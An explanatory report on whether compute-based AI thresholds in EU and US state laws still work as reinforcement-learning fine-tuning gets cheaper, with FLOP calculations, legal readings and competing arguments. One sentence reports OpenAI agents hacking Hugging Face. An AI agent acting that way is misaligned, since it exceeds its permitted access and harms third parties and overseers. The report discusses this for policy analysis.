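# Cheaper reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and compute-based AI governance

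## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the laws that count training compute

Laws in the European Union and three American states determine which AI models to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the better attempts. Researchers keep finding ways to reduce the computation this stage requires, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether counting operations still identifies the models that should be regulated.

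The legislators chose to measure training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total, but it is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers advertise in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. Thresholds are one tool of compute governance, which means steering AI through its computing hardware. Other tools include reporting and monitoring training runs and controlling chips.

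Regulators chose to count training compute mostly because it is practical. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler set out these advantages but conceded that compute is only a rough proxy for risk. They wanted it used as a first filter, with tests of the model helping to determine what its developer must do.

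### Pre-training, post-training and the reinforcement-learning loop

A language model consists largely of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training is everything after that. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model worked examples to imitate.

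RL fine-tuning starts from an existing model, called the base model. The developer supplies tasks and a way to score the results, but does not need to supply worked examples. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The developer draws a batch of prompts, and the model generates a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, for each prompt. A reward function scores each rollout, and the training software uses the scores to update the model's parameters. The updated model then generates rollouts for the next batch of prompts.

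Suppose a prompt asks how many positive divisors 360 has. The model generates eight rollouts, each a stretch of reasoning that ends in an answer. A program compares each answer with the correct one, 24. Three rollouts match and get a reward of 1; the other five get 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, then scores each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward, here 0.375, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.48. Each correct rollout scores about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more probable and those in the wrong ones less so. Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gains as much as a sound derivation. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, they would have provided no training signal, but the developer would still have paid to generate them.

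Checking answers with a program works well for mathematics and code. When no program can judge the result, developers use a second model trained to score answers, or the preferences of human raters. The training loop is the same in all these cases, though one rollout may include many rounds of action and response when the model works with tools.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is expensive because the model has to write its own training data, whereas pre-training uses existing text. Every update also changes the model, so old rollouts go out of date and the model has to write new ones. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. In their own tests, which used shorter responses, it took 49%, and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. Researchers who want to lower the cost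 therefore start with the rollouts. Some of their methods use fewer rollouts, and others generate the same ones faster.

### How to estimate training compute

For many language models one line of arithmetic is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. Training thus costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The six comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and that makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many.

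Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10^25. Another 2 trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold. To reach the American threshold of 10^26, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens in total, or a much larger model.

Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose the same model writes eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens each for a problem harder than the divisors of 360. Generating the 80,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and updating the model on all of them takes another 4.8 × 10^16. Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic here, but it can take most of the time because the model writes one token after another, which leaves much of the chip's capacity idle. A method that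 halves the hours of an RL run may therefore leave unchanged the number of operations that the laws count.

Both rules are approximations for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, P is the number of parameters used per token. Very long contexts add operations that the rules leave out.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission uses this method for one small model. Training it took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which at half of peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

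### The European threshold and what goes into the count

The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough criterion for such a model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider then has heavier duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but must prove it. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities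 or impact to be equivalent. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission's guidelines are more detailed. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they should include the compute used to generate it, even for samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute used to generate all 100.

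Providers may also leave some compute out of the count, including compute spent on public synthetic data, on evaluations, on research that only teaches the staff something, on training reward models, and on training any larger model from which they distil a smaller one. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, even though it costs less to run. The provider's estimate need only be accurate to within 30%.

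The annex on counting does not mention rollouts by name, but its rule for private synthetic data seems to cover them, including those that are discarded, because a rollout is text that the model generates, that the developer normally keeps private, and on which the model then trains. On that reading, all eight attempts at the divisor problem count in full, whether or not the model learned from them. The Commission exempted the training of a reward model but did not say whether the compute that the reward model uses to score rollouts counts. For models without systemic risk, the Commission applies a narrower measure, which includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A provider might argue that this excludes generating rollouts, but the narrower measure does not govern the 10^25 test.

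When a provider fine-tunes its own model, the compute adds to that model's running total, because the Commission treats everything after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model above, that means more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the one-third threshold is an indicative criterion and that the underlying test is whether the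 modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines also set fallback thresholds for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original training compute.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. High-risk systems are a separate category, based largely on how a system is used, and the postponement does not change the 10^25 presumption.

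### The American threshold of 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold for training compute. It required companies to notify the government about models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

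Three states have enacted laws that count training compute. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on safety frameworks and independent audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

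The three definitions are almost identically worded. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same wording.

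Legislators could have counted pre-training compute alone, as Heim and Koessler advised regulators to do in 2024. The two accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But they wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. This argument holds only as long as RL runs stay small. They also argued that downstream developers fine-tuned models repeatedly, which made the compute impractical to measure, and that scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and its compute, described only pre-training.

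None of the three statutes mentions synthetic data or rollouts. Compute for reinforcement learning would ordinarily include generating rollouts, since the loop cannot run without them. But the statutes do not address whether compute used for discarded samples or reward models counts, a question the European Commission does answer. It is even less clear whether the count includes compute used by one model to write pre-training text for another.

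The statutes also have no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule, so it is not entirely clear how they apply to a company that downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and train further, and fine-tunes it with RL. The definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, which suggests that even a small amount of RL on a model already above 10^26 operations produces another frontier model. But California and New York define a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, and a company that used only a thousandth of it for RL does not clearly meet that definition.

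Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year have to publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents.

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models derived from these by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. CSIS suggests that legislators included the distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a capable and reputedly very cheap Chinese model from January 2025. The amendment kept the compute threshold but removed the cost test and the distillation clause, so a small model distilled from a frontier model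 is now covered only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

Few models were known to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the time of the CSIS analysis. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. These estimates come from outside the companies and predate the models of the second half of 2026.

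### Who may change the numbers

| Law | Threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The Legislature; the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The legislature; an office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend updates in its yearly reports from 2028 |
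| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | The General Assembly; the state's emergency management agency may recommend updates in yearly reports, the first due by 1 January 2029 |

The European compute threshold is the easiest to change because the Commission can do it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act itself. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators to the test, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so.

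California nearly adopted a similar arrangement. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with the yearly recommendations. They also wrote into the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for further legislation. In making its recommendations, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria suit a count of operations better than a test of capabilities, because nobody can test a model's capabilities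 before it exists.

Unlike California's department, the New York office may adopt rules to implement the act. It could plausibly use them to settle how developers should count rollouts, but changing the 10^26 threshold would still require a vote of the legislature.

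## The view that cheaper post-training undermines compute rules

A compute threshold works only if dangerous models take more compute to train than harmless ones. Critics argue that this is becoming less true. Once a developer has a good base model, a fairly small amount of RL fine-tuning can make it much more capable, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed.

The general worry predates today's reasoning models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" two months before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed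 structural threat to compute-based governance.

### The argument step by step

Applied to RL fine-tuning, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each depends on a different question of fact.

1. RL fine-tuning adds more capability per FLOP than further pre-training would. Whether this is so depends on how much a cheap RL run can add to a base model.
2. The compute needed for a given gain from RL is falling. Researchers have measured savings from skipping uninformative rollouts, and the question is how large these are in practice.
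3. Legal thresholds are fixed numbers, and the count gives every training FLOP the same weight. The legal texts largely settle this, but the premise matters only if cheaper RL lowers the total that the law counts.
4. Monitoring schemes look for large training runs on large clusters of chips. What needs checking is whether regulators could still detect RL runs that are smaller or spread over several sites.
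5. Therefore, capable models will increasingly fall below the thresholds and escape the monitoring. If the most capable models still need the most compute, this conclusion fails for the models that matter most.

The model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is just below the European threshold of 10^25. Its developer could add a tenth as much compute for RL and still finish below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24. If a new method halved the operations needed for the same gain, the developer could get twice the benefit from RL without crossing the threshold.

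The conclusion also assumes that developers respond to more efficient post-training by using less compute. A developer that can get the same result with half the compute may instead use the full amount to get a better model. Its best model would then still exceed the threshold, while a rival could reproduce last year's best model below it. The argument is therefore more persuasive about dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, than about a law meant to cover whichever models are currently the most advanced. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain advanced AI, treats the fixed level as essential, arguing that thresholds work only if models trained below them remain harmless and advanced models need large, monitored clusters.

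### What a small amount of RL can buy

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter made the fullest case for this view in a joint article published in October 2025. They write that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. They see three problems with relying on that relationship now. Some uses of compute add far more capability than others, developers spend compute on work that the usual sum of pre-training and post-training leaves out, and a deployed model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing time available to it.

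Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scores 48% and o1-high scores 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, they score 50% and 95%. The writers estimate that o1-high's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. They argue that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pre-training instead.

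Only the scores in this comparison were measured. The writers acknowledge in a note that they do not know for certain that OpenAI built o1-high on GPT-4o, and that OpenAI has not published how much compute the extra training took. Their claim about further pre-training is also a judgement, not an experimental result. Some of o1-high's advantage comes from the compute it uses to reason at length before answering each question. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of reasoning training and longer thinking, and is weak evidence of how much the RL run alone contributed.

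The article's other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has a known base model. R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, when RL began, and 71% after 8,000 RL steps. This large gain took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, although it was in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Adding a fifth to the compute of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would bring its total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

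The article's forecast has the same problem. Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and the writers expected that it could soon make up most of total training compute. They conclude that the total will become a worse guide to capability, because a growing share of it adds more capability per operation. But a developer that uses that much compute on RL also has a larger total to report. RL fine-tuning helps a model stay below a threshold only while it adds a lot of capability with little compute, and it may become less productive as it grows. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4 without an obvious leap in performance, though he regards this as inconclusive.

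### Compute that the count leaves out

A developer can also improve a model with compute that isn't counted in the model's total, most clearly through knowledge distillation. The Epoch AI and DeepMind article cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Much of what the student learns depends on the teacher's training, but rules normally count only the compute used to train the student.

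Synthetic data is less of a loophole in Europe, where the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward a model's training total. That compute can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute. The writers point to newer practices that are harder to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create whole practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and scoring rubrics. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing data.

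Reward models matter most for RL because the quality of their scoring limits what the model can learn. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and their reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Since the European Commission exempts the training of reward models, a provider could use a lot of compute to train a very good one, then use it to gain more capability from a small RL run. Only the RL run would add to the model's total. How much capability a provider could gain from this uncounted compute is unknown. Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute also leave out these extra uses, so they can't be used to measure it.

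### Capability bought at deployment

Ord's main concern is compute used after training has finished. A model can perform better by using more compute on each question, either to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and choose the best. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute per question can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much compute in pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, uses 10,000 times more compute per question and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold.

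The estimate roughly supports the example. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes four tenfold steps, which would be equivalent to between 3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000 times as much pre-training, and Ord's assumed 1,000 falls within that range. The weak point is the assumption that the gains continue for all four steps. Ord acknowledges that they often level off after a few orders of magnitude and that pushing further takes substantial research. He replies that developers are making progress, since OpenAI's o3 was able to use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

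Few people could afford to run a model in this way for every query, but someone who wants only a handful of answers could. Ord considers this a particular risk for misuse, for instance by a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. Cheap RL makes the problem worse because developers use RL to teach models to reason productively for longer. Only the developer's modest training run counts towards the threshold, not the computation that users later pay for. Users can also spread that computation over many sites, so a government that watches the largest data centres would learn less about who has access to advanced capabilities.

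Hooker had made a similar objection before reasoning models existed. She listed repeated sampling, step-by-step reasoning, longer inputs and access to outside documents as improvements that add little or nothing to training FLOP. She estimated their value at five to twenty times, the same range that Heim and Koessler accepted while defending thresholds, so the two sides mainly disagreed about how regulators should respond. Tools have a similar effect. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers give the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by connecting it to other software.

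*Beyond Training* (September 2026) compared threshold rules and found that all of them depended on training compute and none imposed duties based on compute used at deployment. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice does require developers to consider deployment compute when they assess a model's risks. But this requirement covers only models already subject to the assessment, which would not normally include a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

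### Too high, the wrong measure, or no workable number

Critics of compute thresholds often conflate three claims: that the threshold is too high, that it measures the wrong thing, and that no threshold can work. These claims call for different remedies, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

Legislators can lower a compute threshold that is too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and that the company favoured a threshold of 10^25 (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The higher threshold may already have had a practical consequence. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first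 rogue AI hacks*, 2026). McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

Lowering the threshold would strengthen the opposite complaint, that compute rules cover too many models. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful legislators had in mind. The think tank also expects efficient models to escape the rules. Both can happen at once, because a fixed threshold can cover ordinary models trained with a lot of compute and miss a better model trained with less.

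The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers focus on the claim that the law measures the wrong thing. They say that developers are changing the whole training process, and that nobody understands well how much capability each kind of compute adds or how the kinds interact. If pre-training were simply becoming more efficient, they say, regulators could keep up by revising the threshold from time to time. Suppose two developers each use 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, one entirely on pre-training and the other with a tenth as much RL as pre-training. If the writers are right about RL, the second model is much more capable, but any threshold on total compute treats the two models alike, wherever legislators set it.

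Hooker comes closest to claiming that no compute threshold can work. She argues that scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but that researchers have a poor record of predicting which practical abilities will follow. She concludes that governments have no scientific basis for choosing a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it about sixfold without appearing markedly riskier than earlier ones.

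Some of Hooker's other evidence supports a more limited conclusion. She notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. But a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a larger one. When a newer model beats an older one, it also shows that methods have improved, which is a reason to revise the threshold but doesn't show that compute is uninformative. Hooker would still use a numerical threshold, but it would change each year and combine compute with other measures.

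The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers do not call for abandoning compute metrics either. They value the practical advantages of counting compute and expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute. They think total compute may still help regulators choose which models to examine, as long as they do not treat it as a measure of what a model can do. Ord reaches a similar view for a different reason. The extra thinking time that improves a small model can also improve one trained with far more compute.

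## The view that compute rules survive cheaper post-training

A better training method usually helps large developers as well as small ones. Defenders of compute rules therefore expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers with the most compute, even as the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. They think regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine.

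### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. The paper had 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply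 chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at the time.

A more efficient RL method does not change who makes the chips. Operations are still as easy to count, although the same number of them now produces a more capable model. The method does weaken the other two properties. A run that needs a third of the compute can use a smaller cluster, which is harder to find, and keeping someone out of the largest data centres achieves less if a modest one is enough. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute becomes somewhat harder to govern each year as training gets cheaper and easier to spread over several sites.

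They think the damage this does depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. The compute needed to match a particular model, such as GPT-4, falls every year, but they expected the compute needed to build the best model of the day to keep rising as long as scaling kept improving models.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three imperfect correlations: compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They conclude that such a crude measure should trigger only fairly light and provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results, which are more informative but harder to obtain, should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role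 of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly describes the threshold as a regulatory trigger that picks out a subset of models.

Regulators in other fields work this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, without treating the number of users as a measure of harm.

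Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for a compute threshold than catching a harmless one. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to pay for tests and paperwork, and in the EU it can then argue that the model does not belong in the category. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody will examine it. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it learns that the model exists, and the American definitions of a frontier model provide no way to cover a model below the threshold. This is a reason to set the threshold low enough to catch some harmless models, as long as the regulator has the staff to deal with them.

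Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to base the threshold on what finished systems such as ChatGPT can do, rather than on the pre-trained models behind them. Regulators could then lower the threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for future post-training methods. If finished systems began to look dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, for example, the threshold would be 10^25. That margin would cover improvements equivalent to at most a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Writing in mid-2024, before the first reasoning models, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve incrementally, without letting a model skip several generations of scaling. They also noted that some post-training techniques work better on larger models.

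### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Hardware converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both conversions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such improvements let more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect). They also give every developer, including those that spend the most, more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

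Suppose a large developer can use 9 × 10^26 FLOP and a small one 9 × 10^24, a hundred times less. With current methods, a certain dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so neither can reach it. Then a new method triples training efficiency for both. The large developer can now train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP under the old method, which is enough for the dangerous capability. The small developer can train one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25, and it still has a hundred times less compute than the large one. If efficiency keeps tripling while both budgets stay the same, the small developer will reach the capability after the fifth tripling.

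| Triplings | FLOP needed for the capability | Large developer (9 × 10^26) | Small developer (9 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^27 | No | No |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

In this simple model, if the large developer has R times as much compute and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the small developer is ln R / ln g years behind. With R = 100, the gap is about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year and two years if it improves tenfold. Faster progress therefore shortens the warning time even when everyone benefits equally, while a large developer that keeps raising its budget lengthens it. When the small developer reaches the capability, its model still counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European and the American thresholds, so the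 rules would not cover it even though they would have covered the first model with the capability.

### How much warning this gives

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will generally encounter dangerous capabilities first. They call the time before such a capability spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". In that time, governments could require leading developers to test for the capability and share their findings, and could tighten controls on DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment. Defenders could use the stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. But the critical period is useful only if someone notices the capability and a defence is possible. In biology there may be no defence, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

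The example also assumes that both developers gain equally from better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined whether this has been true of pre-training. They removed innovations from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations they tested made less than a twofold difference, and that difference did not seem to depend on scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more compute.

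Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times more efficient at that scale since 2012, compared with perhaps 20 times for training runs of only 10^16 FLOP. Most of the difference came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data. In pre-training, algorithmic progress therefore seems to have helped developers with a lot of compute most.

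This helps the case for thresholds, but it is weak evidence about RL, which the study left out. The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, so its figures for 2023 also depend on a long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If they faced a lasting limit on compute, they might find methods that make better use of small runs. It is hard to measure how gains differ with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, assumes in its main analysis that gains are the same at every scale and leaves the alternative for later work.

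In January 2025, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang applied the argument to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that many people took as proof that compute no longer mattered. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Heim and Huang replied that the same efficiency gains would probably let other companies build more powerful systems on larger clusters. They also suspected that DeepSeek had needed plenty of compute to discover those gains, since it had run a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s.

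Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the argument, because their users can start from capabilities they could not have afforded to train. Suppose the large developer in the example publishes its base model, and adding the dangerous capability then takes only 10^24 FLOP of RL. The small developer can afford that immediately, so the four-year warning disappears. Stolen parameters would have the same effect. Small amounts of fine-tuning can already do harm. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. Cheaper RL makes the problem worse because it reduces the only training cost the small developer still has to pay.

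The lead can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute now gives the leaders almost no advantage and others can catch up. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, achieved superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations.

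Even if large developers keep their lead, the access effect eventually lets many others reach each capability. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing large developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". For capabilities too dangerous to let spread, they suggest that governments may need stronger measures, such as moratoria on specific areas of research. Heim and Huang similarly argue that export controls on chips can delay the spread of capabilities but cannot stop it.

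### Effective compute

A threshold could in principle keep up with better methods by using effective compute, the compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements. If a developer uses C FLOP with methods m times as efficient as a reference method, its effective compute is m × C. After one tripling, the small developer's 9 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold. The threshold would stay at roughly the same level of performance, and developers could no longer avoid it by adopting better methods. But it would also cover more and more small developers, including startups and academics. Heim and Koessler saw a dilemma in this, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, to keep covering the same capabilities, and also a reason to raise it, to spare small developers.

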